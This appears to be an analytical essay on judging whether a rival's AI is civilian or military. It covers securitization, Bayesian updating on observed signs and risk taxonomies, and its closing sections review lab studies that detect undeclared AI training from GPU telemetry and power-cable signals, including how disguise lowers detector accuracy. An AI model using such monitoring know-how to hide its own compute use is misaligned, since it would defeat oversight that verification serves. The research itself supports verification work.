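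In *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, defenders of the theory object that many participants were inattentive or not native speakers of the language used, and that some translations changed the meaning. They also report a new study in which distance in time did have an effect.

Neither side studied ministers or intelligence analysts. Max could drop the psychology without losing much, because secrecy explains the same pattern more simply. Officials know little about a rival's classified AI, which gives them reason to be cautious.

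### Three ways to move the boundary

If "high" and "low" are labels, governments and companies can try to change them. Max calls the attempt to turn commercial AI into a security matter a "securitization offensive". Securitization can succeed whether or not the threat is real. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells explain in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it requires someone to name the threat, something to protect and an audience that accepts the case for exceptional measures.

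In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule, saying such chips were not for sale to "our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced*, 2026). He defended a restriction on trade by naming an enemy and a lead to protect. Max's own example is the October 2022 controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which turned a commercial supply chain into a strategic one.

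Others try to keep AI commercial. Max describes European policymakers who cited the cost and the lack of any direct threat when they resisted American pressure to break with Chinese AI suppliers. Researchers who publish openly and work with foreign colleagues have a similar effect by keeping people in contact.

A state can also benefit from leaving the origin of its AI unclear. Max's example is China's military-civil fusion, a strategy for using civilian technology to modernise the armed forces. Companies with military ties can use foreign chips, data and research as commercial businesses, then pass what they learn to the army. They would lose that access if they were clearly labelled as military. But a company with general-purpose products looks ambiguous even if nobody planned it, and Max gives no way to tell a government that is exploiting ambiguity from one whose companies sell to everyone.

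He thinks a security label is more likely to stick when the technology could plausibly give a decisive military advantage, when security agencies control the information about it, and when rivalry is already intense. Commercial motives can matter too. Casier describes American officials urging Europeans to replace Russian gas with American gas in the name of freedom, and suspects the main aim was to sell more gas.

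Max asks whether foreign partners should treat Alibaba and Tencent as commercial companies or as security threats. In 2026 the American government did both. Huamani and Rugaber (2026), in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, report that by May the Commerce Department had approved licences covering 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties. These included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, although the Pentagon has identified both as having ties to the Chinese military. The contradiction may be smaller than it looks, since Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the Pentagon added some buyers to its list of such companies only after they got their licences, and an approval does not mean that a sale took place. Still, two departments of one government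 treated the same companies differently, whereas Max mostly treats a state as a single actor with a single strategy.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found a similar split in American documents when they sorted passages from 25 texts by theme. In a 2019 report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, militarisation accounted for 10.67 per cent of the labelled passages and regulation for 3.34 per cent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60 and 20.32 per cent. The report presented AI as part of a contest with an adversary, while the order treated it mainly as a risk to manage.

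### A political line with observable features

Max calls the boundary "constructed rather than inherent", but he also says that it rests on observable features such as who makes decisions and to whom they answer. Both claims can be true, because a government chooses where to draw the line, but the features make some choices easier to defend than others. For example, a government would find it hard to defend classifying a secret missile programme as a consumer business.

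Max uses "high-AGI" both for systems that have certain features and for systems that governments treat as strategic, but he has no rule for deciding between the two when they disagree. Political decisions can also change the features. If a government classifies a research project, the project gains the features in the governance row, secrecy and national command. An analyst who then cites the secrecy as evidence that the project is high-AGI is only citing a result of the government's decision.

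*Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) makes the best case for observable features. Kot argues that civilian technology is harder to tell from military technology in a country where companies are subordinate to the state and civilian and military industry are closely connected. As American officials came to see China this way, they moved from restricting particular users to restricting the whole country. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese entries citing military use on one American trade blacklist rose from 132 to 712.

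That number is a count of American decisions, however, and it could have risen because Washington looked harder or became more suspicious. Kot concedes that hostility may produce both the restrictions and the belief that a rival's companies all serve its army. The history he describes gives some reason to think so. In the 1980s the United States supplied China with military technology because both opposed the Soviet Union, when China was only beginning to move away from a planned economy. Kot also notes that Chinese planners modelled military-civil fusion partly on close study of the American defence industry. Beijing could use the same features to classify many American AI companies as high-AGI.

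Even careful observers can disagree about how to classify a company. The Pentagon, for example, put the smartphone maker Xiaomi on its list of Chinese military companies, then removed it under legal pressure from the company.

A commercial model that an army adopts fits both the commercial and state categories. OpenAI built the models reportedly used in the Pentagon's drone trial as general products, so they rate low on architecture and tempo, but their use in the trial rates high on purpose and chain of command. Max recognises that systems can cross the boundary and says his framework can show when they do. But a model can have civilian and military users at the same time, without having moved from one category to the other. The labels would work better for programmes and uses than for models.

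### Cooperation alongside rivalry

Max predicts "fragmented coexistence", in which countries keep cooperating on commercial AI, for example on technical standards and safety research, while competing without much restraint over military AI. He thinks neither pattern will spread far into the other, and that this split could last indefinitely.

His main evidence is the EU's relationship with Russia, which he calls a stable equilibrium with persisting energy cooperation. That was a fair description when Casier wrote in 2020, but Max published in October 2025, more than three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Official figures in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *EU approves plan to phase out Russian gas imports by 2028* (2025) show Russia's share of the EU's pipeline gas falling from 40 per cent in 2021 to about 11 per cent in 2024. In January 2026 EU governments approved a ban on the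 rest, to be complete by autumn 2027, according to S&P Global's *EU grants final approval to end Russian gas, LNG imports* (2026).

Casier had been more careful, writing only that the awkward combination might last for a while. Later events fit his view that conflict affects trade through deliberate decisions. But this view gives little reassurance about AI, because governments can make such decisions at any time.

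Max's prediction is also hard to disprove because he does not say how much cooperation has to survive, or for how long. The American chip approvals fit it, since the two rivals were still trading. Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips by November 2026, but that also fits if some other cooperation continued.

He offers no data of his own but lists four questions for later research: whether this fragmentation appears as AI improves, which attempts at securitization succeed and why, how where the boundary is drawn affects cooperation, and whether psychological distance influences real decisions about AI. Answering them would require a way to score the features without knowing which label a government had chosen.

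### Labels that come true

Max himself raises the most serious objection to calling commercial AI strategic, which is that the label can create the threat it describes. Suppose Washington decides a Chinese AI company is an arm of the state and cuts off its chips. The company turns to Beijing for money and domestic chips, and stops publishing its research. Its engineers lose touch with American colleagues who might have vouched for them. American analysts then see a secretive company that depends on the state, and conclude they were right. The company now has several features of high-AGI, but it acquired them because of the label.

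If this is how it works, later evidence cannot show whether the original judgement was correct, because an innocent company and a guilty one would end up looking much the same. Chinese leaders hear the argument too. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* warns that American talk of a race could persuade them that they must not lose one. He and Heeks reviewed writing on an "AI cold war" and found critics who think the story exaggerates China's abilities, serves technology companies and defence contractors, and feeds self-reinforcing militarisation.

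The gas trade between the EU and Russia offers a precedent. Casier cites research by Andrej Krickovic, who found that the EU tried to depend less on Russian supplies while Russia tried to depend less on European customers. Each side's precautions made the other feel less secure.

But some threats exist before anyone names them. Europeans treated Russian gas as ordinary business for years, which did not prevent the invasion of Ukraine and left them more exposed when it came. American officials justified the 2022 controls on China by saying that the Chinese army had used supercomputers to help design nuclear weapons and advanced missiles. If they were right, the military use came before the controls. But the rivalry was already under way, since the United States had banned arms sales to China after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, so there is no clear starting point for deciding who provoked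 whom.

The objection is most convincing for secrecy, distrust and a company's dependence on the state, because restrictions can easily cause all three. It is less convincing for weapons work that began before the restrictions. Evidence from before a restriction should therefore count for more than later evidence, and a record of what an army bought or used should count for more than a company's reluctance to talk.

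Governments can also respond to a danger without naming an enemy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer to treat AI as a risk to manage. They point out that industries such as aviation and medicine already require developers to report on their training and tests. They accept that national security arguments sometimes help everyone, because a government that makes its companies guard their model weights against a rival also keeps those weights from terrorists. They see more danger when the aim is to win a race. In the extreme case they describe, a country that fears falling behind might attack its rival's data centres.

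## How the ratings enter an assessment of risk

To manage the risk from a rival's AI, a government has to estimate how large the risk is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows where distinguishability would enter the estimate. Neither Hickey's framework nor Max's contains this calculation, and its numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose analysts are watching a rival's new data centre. Before they look at any pictures, they think there is a 20 per cent chance that it mainly serves the army. This is their prior suspicion. Then they observe something, such as an unusually large set of cooling units. They ask how often they would see this at a military site and how often at a civilian one, and update their suspicion:

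posterior odds = prior odds × P(observation | military) / P(observation | civilian)

The likelihood ratio is P(observation | military), the probability of seeing the sign if the site is military, divided by the probability of seeing it if the site is civilian. A 20 per cent chance that a site is military means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If 60 per cent of military sites and 50 per cent of civilian sites had large cooling units, the ratio would be 1.2. Seeing the units would raise the odds to 0.3, or a probability of 23 per cent, so the analysts would have learned very little.

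Now suppose they see soldiers guarding the gate, and that 50 per cent of military sites have such guards but only 5 per cent of civilian sites do. The ratio is 10, so the probability they assign to the site being military rises from 20 to 71 per cent.

| Prior suspicion | After a ratio of 1.2 | After a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 71% |
| 40% | 44% | 87% |
| 60% | 64% | 94% |

Low distinguishability means a ratio close to 1, so prior suspicion determines the result. Two officials who start at 20 and 60 per cent are still about 40 points apart after studying the cooling units, and each can reasonably claim that the pictures fit what they already believed. The evidence of the soldiers would narrow the gap to just over 20 points.

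More observations help only if they are independent. Ten independent signs, each with a ratio of 1.2, would together raise a 20 per cent suspicion to 61 per cent. But cooling units, power lines and chip deliveries are all mainly evidence of a site's size, so an analyst who multiplied their ratios together would count that size three times.

The absence of a sign is also evidence, though often weaker. Half of the military sites in the example have no soldiers at the gate, so an unguarded gate reduces the suspicion only from 20 to 12 per cent. A rival who knew what the analysts were looking for could move the guards indoors, and the analysts would then learn even less from an unguarded gate.

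The probability of seeing the sign at a civilian site is usually the hardest number to find. For an automatic alarm, this is the false-alarm rate, which engineers can measure in a laboratory when they test ways of monitoring chips. Nobody has a comparable figure for a sign such as vapour over a cooling tower in Inner Mongolia.

### Time left to respond

Besides the updated suspicion, a government should consider what countermeasures would cost and whether it can wait for more evidence. Suppose countermeasures would cost a quarter as much as the harm they would prevent. If officials had to decide at once, countermeasures would be worth taking once suspicion passed 25 per cent, so the evidence of soldiers would justify them but the evidence of cooling units would not. If the rival still needs a year to train a model and adapt it for military use, officials may do better to wait for more evidence,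 even if their suspicion is at 71 per cent.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI policy in general. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Acting early against a rival state can also feed the security dilemma.

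The development stage therefore affects the estimate by changing both the likelihood ratio and the time left to act. Hickey's account implies that inputs have a ratio near 1, but they leave plenty of time. A deployed weapon may be much easier to recognise but may leave little time to act.

Some recent changes in training methods make inputs less useful on both counts. Bengio and colleagues report that developers can increasingly spread training over several data centres, which makes one enormous campus a less reliable sign of an ambitious programme. Developers can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a more powerful one. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. An army that used this method could go from a civilian model to a specialised one with very little warning.

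### When risks arise

Published frameworks for AI risk also use stages, but for a different purpose. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report*, proposed a three-stage model in early 2024. Arda (2024), in *Taxonomy to Regulation*, summarises it as follows:

- In training, the main risk is misalignment, where a system pursues aims that its developers did not intend.
- In deployment, it is misuse by people.
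- In social diffusion, as AI spreads through society, it is systemic risk.

Competition makes all three risks more likely, because developers and governments that fear falling behind have reasons to cut corners. Arda thinks the model oversimplifies by suggesting that the risks arrive in sequence, but finds the division by stage useful.

Clare defines his stages by when harm arises, whereas Hickey's are based on where an observer can look. The two sets of stages don't match well. Clare puts AI weapons under misuse, in the deployment stage, and wars that move too fast for people to control under diffusion. Military AI therefore appears in two of his stages, and neither requires anyone to work out whether a particular system is military. His model could help a government decide which dangers to prepare for, but it couldn't help the government judge whether a particular data centre in a neighbouring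 country is one of those dangers.

Arda's own taxonomy lists twelve risks to domestic and international politics, in four categories:

| Category | Risks |
|---|---|
| **Geopolitical pressures** | An AI arms race; autonomous weapons; a "technopolar" world in which technology companies rival states |
| **Malicious usage** | Misinformation and disinformation; defamation; cyber attacks |
| **Environmental, social and ethical risks** | Environmental damage; job losses and other economic harm; bias, discrimination and lack of accountability |
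| **Privacy and trust violations** | Surveillance; censorship; erosion of trust |

The geopolitical category concerns rivalry between states. Arda argues that even if the competition over AI is not strictly an arms race, it works like a security dilemma, because states do not know how powerful AI weapons will be or how others intend to use them. One state may rush to deploy a weapon early while another holds back to build a better one, and either choice can make the competition worse.

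Arda gives an example from 2023, when Russian jets damaged the propeller of an American surveillance drone in international airspace and forced it down. People were watching from a control room. He suggests that an AI pilot might have mistaken the harassment for a serious attack and retaliated automatically. This is a real danger, but it has little to do with telling civilian from military AI, since everyone knew whose drone it was.

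Distinguishability would fit better in another taxonomy that Arda reviews, which Ioana Puscas wrote for the UN's disarmament research institute. Her three main risks to global security are miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. Mistaking a commercial data centre for a military one would be a miscalculation, and a likelihood ratio could help estimate how often such mistakes would happen. Arda's taxonomy lists dangers without estimating how likely they are, so a rating of the evidence doesn't fit into it.

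### From hazard to war

A list of risks does not explain how any of them would lead to harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, tries to do this by dividing each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. A hazard is a potential source of harm. An event is a change in circumstances that releases it, and a consequence is what follows. Chin applies the method to six risks, including these four:

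| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | A model with relevant capabilities | Someone releases a harmful agent | Mass injury and death |
| Cyber attack | A model that can help with attacks | Someone carries out an attack | Damage to infrastructure, supply chains or international relations |
| Gradual loss of control | AI systems with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | People lose their autonomy |
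| Geopolitical conflict | An unstable international environment | "Could be triggered by any event" | International conflict and war |

The method works well for assessing the risk of a biological attack. Chin treats a model's biological knowledge as a hazard because it is dual-use and may lead to harm. Developers can reduce this knowledge, and governments can prepare for a pandemic in case that fails.

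It works less well for geopolitical conflict, as Chin acknowledges. He calls such conflict a second-order risk, because the harm comes from the race to develop AI and not directly from anything the AI does. He also calls it non-linear, because a minor incident can escalate into a much larger one. He compares it to the Cold War, when the rivalry between the superpowers worsened wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan that also had local causes.

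If any event could start the conflict, an analyst has no particular event to watch for. Chin concludes that the remedy has less to do with how people develop and deploy AI than with "managing geopolitical relationships".

The Bayesian example partly supports this conclusion. With a likelihood ratio of 1.2, if better relations cut prior suspicion from 20 to 10 per cent, the final figure would fall from 23 to 12 per cent. A photograph of cooling units could not reassure a government that much. But Chin is too quick to separate the technology from the relationship. If inspectors had a sign with a ratio of 10, an honest state could more easily prove its honesty, which might also improve relations.

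Chin's pathway could be made more specific. For example, the hazard might be a large data centre that serves both banks and the army, the event a false report that the centre is about to support an attack, and the consequence a strike on the centre. Distinguishability would then affect the probability of the event. Chin assigns no probabilities or levels of severity to any of his six risks.

### What official assessments use

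Governments have to judge the geopolitical risk of AI in any case. In its Annual Threat Assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) classifies AI mainly by the developer's country. It calls China the most capable competitor and says China aims to displace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030. It cites China's large talent pool, extensive datasets, government funding and international partnerships as evidence of its strength. It also discusses advanced chips and describes how AI has already influenced targeting in recent conflicts.

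In Hickey's classification, the chips and data would be inputs and the targeting would be a system use case. The agencies do not organise the discussion by stage, though, or separate China's commercial AI from its state programmes. In their section on AI, they do not rate how easily anyone could tell civilian from military use.

The agencies used similar categories the year before. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) quotes the 2025 assessment's description of China's "multifaceted, national-level strategy" to become the most influential AI power by 2030. That edition also covered Russia's use of AI on the battlefield, especially against drones. According to Defense One, the 2026 edition gives AI more prominence but treats it more as something that affects all the other threats than as a separate one.

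The agencies discuss the problems that distinguishability is meant to capture, but only in connection with technologies other than AI. They say that dual-use technologies make it harder to detect programmes for weapons of mass destruction. They also expect that safer and more capable American satellites "will pose a security dilemma to U.S. competitors" and will probably lead those competitors to seek new weapons. The same reasoning could apply to a new American data centre, but the agencies do not discuss this in their section on AI.

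Other sections of the assessment often express uncertainty with words such as "probably" and "almost certainly", for example to say that China will probably keep trying to prepare for unification with Taiwan without a war. The AI section gives no such estimate of how likely China is to turn its civilian AI to military use.

The *International AI Safety Report*, on which more than 100 experts worked, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Bengio and colleagues also divide AI development into six stages:

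1. collecting and preparing data
2. pre-training
3. fine-tuning and other post-training
4. combining models with other components into a system
5. deployment and release
6. monitoring and updates after deployment

This account of how developers make a model is more detailed than Hickey's, but it is meant to explain the process and show where policies might affect it. For instance, limits on access to computing power matter most in pre-training. Bengio and colleagues do not rate how much each stage reveals about military use, and none of their chapters on risk deals specifically with war between states.

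They discuss open-weight models separately because developers cannot recall them. That distinction concerns access to a model and applies whatever its country of origin. They also report that criminals and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI, and that it remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. That uncertainty is close to Jervis's question about which side has the advantage.

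None of these assessments uses distinguishability ratings in its judgements about AI. With no public record of official estimates using the ratings, there is no way to check whether they make such estimates more accurate. Intelligence agencies may still consider the problem, since the American assessment is unclassified and policymakers are offered more information in private.

### Labels are not probabilities

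Hickey's ratings of "low", "medium" and "high" are ordinal, meaning that they give an order but not the distance between levels. An official who scored them as 1, 2 and 3 would assume that the gap between low and medium equals the gap between medium and high, and Hickey gives no evidence for that.

It would be worse to read "low distinguishability" as a high probability that a system is military. The label describes the quality of the evidence, so it is a reason to leave the prior probability roughly unchanged, whether it was 5 or 60 per cent.

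A more defensible approach is to give each label a range of likelihood ratios and check whether the decision changes within that range. If "low" means anything from 1 to 2, a 20 per cent suspicion ends up between 20 and 33 per cent. A government that would act only above 50 per cent would not act on any value in that range, but one that would act above 25 per cent needs a better estimate because its decision depends on which value is right.

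### Counting capability twice

Analysts commonly estimate risk by multiplying the probability of an attack by the harm it would cause. Suppose they put the probability of an attack by a rival at 20 per cent and the harm at 100 units, for an expected harm of 20 units. If the rival then releases a much better general-purpose model, and they judge that an attack using it would do twice as much harm, the expected harm rises to 40 units, assuming the probability stays the same.

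If they also double the probability to 40 per cent because such a powerful model looks threatening, the expected harm becomes 80. They have then counted the same improvement twice, as evidence of intent and as size of harm, so a doubling of the danger looks like a fourfold increase.

A capability can properly count towards both only if a military programme would be more likely than a civilian one to develop it. The ability to guide a particular missile would meet that test, but general skill at reasoning or programming would not, because companies want it just as much as armies do.

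A reader of the American assessment could easily make this mistake. Its foreword promises warning of changes in adversaries' "intent and capabilities", but most of what it reports about China's AI concerns capability. The one clear statement of intent is that China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, an ambition that a purely commercial power could share.

An official can also count origin twice. They may start with a suspicion of 60 per cent because a company is Chinese, then cite its nationality again as a reason to go higher. A higher figure would require evidence that distinguishes this company from other Chinese companies, such as a contract with the army.

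## Laboratory measurements: what outsiders can learn about AI chips in use

Engineers have begun to measure false-alarm rates for systems that monitor AI chips. They attach a sensor to a chip, or use the chip's own instruments, and try to work out what kind of job the chip is running.

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, distinguishes completeness, accounting for every chip, from correctness, checking that the owners use the chips as declared. Satellites can readily detect sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, far less than the Horinger campus could draw. But *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that a steady load of 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, does not identify a site as an AI data centre, because other large facilities draw as much. Training produces distinctive network traffic, but that traffic stays inside the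 building.

### Why training leaves a trace

To produce an output, a chip runs the input through the model's parameters, which is called a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the model's error, and a parameter update, which makes those changes. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) explains that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a piece of text therefore takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it.

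A chip doing inference can get through more text in the same time, so a chip does not necessarily draw three times as much power during training. The way power draw changes over time is more revealing. During the update, the chip mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so its power draw dips briefly before the next forward pass begins. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that this dip was the clearest sign of training.

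Inference has its own pattern of chip use. The chip is busy calculating while it reads a prompt, but how fast it writes the answer, one token at a time, depends mostly on the speed of its memory. Non-AI jobs, such as rendering video or mining cryptocurrency, use the chip in other ways.

A snapshot of how hard a chip is working can still be misleading. Rahman and Tajdari ran non-training jobs in 286 configurations on one type of data-centre chip. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to data moved was within the range for training.

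### Readings from the chip itself

Rahman and Tajdari therefore used a series of readings. They carried out 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 covered other computing or idle chips. Once a second they recorded nine readings the chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed.

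The researchers cut the recordings into 30-second samples and used them to develop a classifier, a program that labels each sample as training or not training. It combines the votes of 400 decision trees, each of which sorts samples by a series of yes-or-no tests. On runs not used to develop it, the classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It correctly labelled 98.9 per cent of the training samples (its recall) and wrongly labelled 3.06 per cent of the other samples as training (its false-positive rate). Accuracy falls when operators try to disguise their work.

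The classifier also has to work on jobs and chips that its developers did not record. When Rahman and Tajdari left out one ordinary job at a time and tested the classifier on that job, its average accuracy was 97.6 per cent. Changing the chip could reduce accuracy much more. Classifiers developed on a single consumer chip were often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips, but those developed on eight chip models were right over 99 per cent of the time on the ninth. An inspector would therefore need recordings from a wide range of chips.

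All nine models came from Nvidia, so the results may not apply to Huawei's chips, the ones that matter at Horinger. Some evidence suggests that the general approach works on other hardware. *HAWC-Leak* (2026) reports that AI and cryptographic jobs have distinct power patterns on FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure. But those jobs are easier to tell apart than training and inference.

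An inspector would also have to trust the readings, which pass through equipment the operator controls. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the tamper-resistant hardware that trustworthy reports would require, and says much of it still needs research.

### Readings from the power cable

Inspectors can instead use their own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. The coil picks up the cables' magnetic field, which changes with the current, and they recorded its signal ten million times a second. They collected 930 ordinary five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI workloads.

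The classifier distinguished between training, inference and non-AI computing. It was right 97 per cent of the time on language models that were not used to develop it, compared with 55 per cent for always guessing training. Accuracy was still about 95 per cent with 1/256 as many readings, so the extreme recording speed was unnecessary.

The test was easier than real monitoring in several ways. Each recording contained one job, and every training recording included at least one complete parameter update. The inference jobs processed input text but generated none, although generating answers is a large part of a chatbot's work. The non-AI workloads were mostly simple operations such as sorting numbers or multiplying matrices. A weather forecast or a bank's fraud checks would combine many of these operations and might be harder to classify.

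In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether a chip was doing the work its operator declared. He made 23.4 hours of recordings of one H200's supply current. In his main test, he gave a detector examples of the declared work only, which was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. The detector flagged anything that looked different, including at least 99.9 per cent of the samples recorded while the chip was training a model.

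He also ran the detector continuously, as an inspector might. It detected all 188 episodes of undeclared training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. The detector raised no alarms during those 28 minutes, when the chip was generating answers, but a test that short can't rule out a true rate of up to about six false alarms an hour.

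The monitor needed a complete set of recordings of declared work. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time that the chip was idle. This is a serious practical problem for a site with many customers, where the operator would have to declare a great many jobs and the inspector would have to record them all. Kimpson's experiment used a single model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

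His results also suggest that a classifier developed in one laboratory may not work reliably in another. He tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on his own recordings, which came from the same type of chip and the same kind of sensor as theirs. One mislabelled 2.4 per cent of his prompt-reading samples as training, and the other mislabelled all of them. The two laboratories had recorded and filtered the signal differently, which may partly explain these results, but an inspector could not have predicted either one from the published accuracy.

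### One alarm in four

High accuracy does not mean that most alarms are correct. Suppose an inspector monitors a site that has declared only inference, and 1 per cent of the samples are in fact training. With the recall and false-positive rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured, 10,000 samples would give roughly these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | 99 | 1 | 100 |
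| **Not training** | 303 | 9,597 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 402 | 9,598 | 10,000 |

Only 99 of the 402 alarms, about one in four, are correct. The classifier rarely misclassifies a sample, but 99 times as many samples can trigger a false alarm as a correct one.

The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. It is 98.9 divided by 3.06, or about 32, which is far higher than the ratio of 10 in the example of soldiers at a gate. But the prior odds here are 1 to 99, so an alarm raises them only to about 1 to 3.

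The figure was much higher in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, where 97.4 per cent of the samples labelled as training were correctly labelled. This is because training accounted for more than 60 per cent of their runs, leaving fewer other samples that could be mistaken for training. If 10 per cent of samples at a real site were training, about 78 per cent of the training labels would be correct, and if half were, 97 per cent would be.

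The 1 per cent is an assumption, and it would be far too low for an AI company's research cluster. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists many ways such companies use computing power, including several phases of training, experiments, evaluations, coding agents for their own staff and services for customers. It says the companies probably track the split among these uses closely. Outsiders can estimate the split from spending, but not in detail.

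At a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent, a chip that never trained anything would still raise about 88 alarms a day, because a day contains 2,880 samples of 30 seconds. Nobody could investigate that many alarms from each of several thousand chips. The absence of an alarm is quite informative, however, since only about one in 9,000 samples without an alarm would come from training.

### When more samples help

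An inspector can wait for a second alarm before acting. If the errors in the samples are independent, two alarms in a row raise the probability of training from 1 per cent to 91 per cent, and three raise it to 99.7 per cent. If whatever causes a false alarm in one sample also causes one in the next, the probability stays at about 25 per cent after the second alarm.

Random noise tends to produce independent errors, but a legitimate job that resembles training will keep resembling it, so the inspector could collect a thousand samples and misclassify the job every time. Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that many of their errors came from this kind of persistent resemblance. Accuracy was between 98.2 and 99.0 per cent for samples of every length from 15 seconds to two minutes, whereas it should have kept rising if longer samples were averaging out noise.

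Kimpson found both kinds. Across five recordings of the chip writing answers, his detector wrongly flagged 5 of 850 samples, the first in each recording, evidently because something about starting the job looked unusual. These errors didn't set off his monitor, which raises an alarm only if it flags three of five successive samples.

That rule would not help with slower changes. In another test, Kimpson trained the detector on only about four minutes of data from one day, recorded while the chip was generating answers. It then flagged 29 per cent of the samples of the same job from other days, compared with 11 per cent from the rest of the original recording. Watching for longer on another day would mostly have repeated the error. Recording the declared work over several days, as he did for his main test, would work better. Samples from different days, or from sensors that measure different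 things, are also more likely to be independent than those taken a few seconds apart.

### From one chip to a data centre

The largest machines in these experiments had eight chips. An inspector is more likely to have a meter on the cable that supplies a whole building, where thousands of chips, power supplies and cooling systems contribute to the reading.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tries to bridge this gap with a simulation. In a large training run, all the chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their combined power draw rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no shared rhythm because users' requests arrive and finish at different times. The training rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so the paper tracks it with a method astronomers use to search for gravitational waves.

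When the simulated operator did not try to hide, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It needed only a meter that took two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second.

Even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate per five-minute sample would mean about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. For longer periods, Kimpson and colleagues score each sample, multiply the scores together and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A typical innocent sample scores about 0.7, which lowers the product. The most suspicious possible sample scores about 35, so two of those at the start would raise an alarm. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the method produced three false alarms. But it assumes that errors in different samples are independent, and the researchers warn that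 a persistent load at a real site might break this assumption for weeks.

Kimpson and colleagues mention that large batches of inference, repetitive non-AI calculations and even a chip's own power controls can also produce a regular rhythm. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that readings for a whole data centre would be ineffective if power-hungry non-AI jobs ran there too, and recommend keeping AI in separate buildings.

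The simulation is promising, but all of its power data are synthetic. The model of training relies on published measurements, while Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. The single-chip experiments cannot supply the missing data. On one chip they measured, the training rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4 per cent, because a chip working alone never has to wait for others. Training might therefore be easier to recognise in a large data centre than on one chip, but confirming this would require measuring the power draw of a real data centre.

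### What the chip is for

Hickey rated the distinguishability of computing power as low to medium without specifying the observer, but these experiments show that it depends heavily on who is observing. An inspector with a trusted sensor on a chip can distinguish training from inference quite well, at least in a laboratory. A foreign government with only satellite pictures can't use this method unless the chip's owner lets it install a sensor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses such sensors as one of several ways to check an agreement.

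These studies identify the type of computation, but none tests whether an observer can tell if the work is civilian or military. If a company fine-tuned a model to count lorries and an army fine-tuned the same model to spot missiles, both would run forward passes, backward passes and weight updates using images of the same size, so their power readings would probably be similar. Researchers could test this by running both jobs on one chip and checking whether a classifier can distinguish the readings.

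Knowing the type of computation might still help if armies trained models much more or less often than companies did. But if chips at military and civilian sites both spent 40 per cent of their time on training, even a perfect training detector would not help tell the sites apart (its likelihood ratio for military use would be 1). None of these studies measures how often armies train models.

Kimpson's approach has the same limit, even though it checks what the operator declared. If an army used the model a bank had declared, and used it the same way the bank does, the current could still match the declaration.

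Rahman and Tajdari cite as an advantage that their readings do not expose a model's weights or training data. Companies would accept such monitoring more readily, but evidence of a military purpose would be in the training data and users' requests. Physical signals can sometimes reveal such content. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that reconstructed users' text from the way some models divide work among their parts. An inspector who did this would be reading private messages, which few companies or governments would allow.

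*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that verifying that nobody uses civilian chips for prohibited military work might require checks on all civilian uses. These could include devices that detect and block certain biological data. More speculatively, it proposes that a device might recognise that it was operating a military drone and lock itself. Both ideas depend on examining what the chip is processing, which goes well beyond recognising that it is being used for training.

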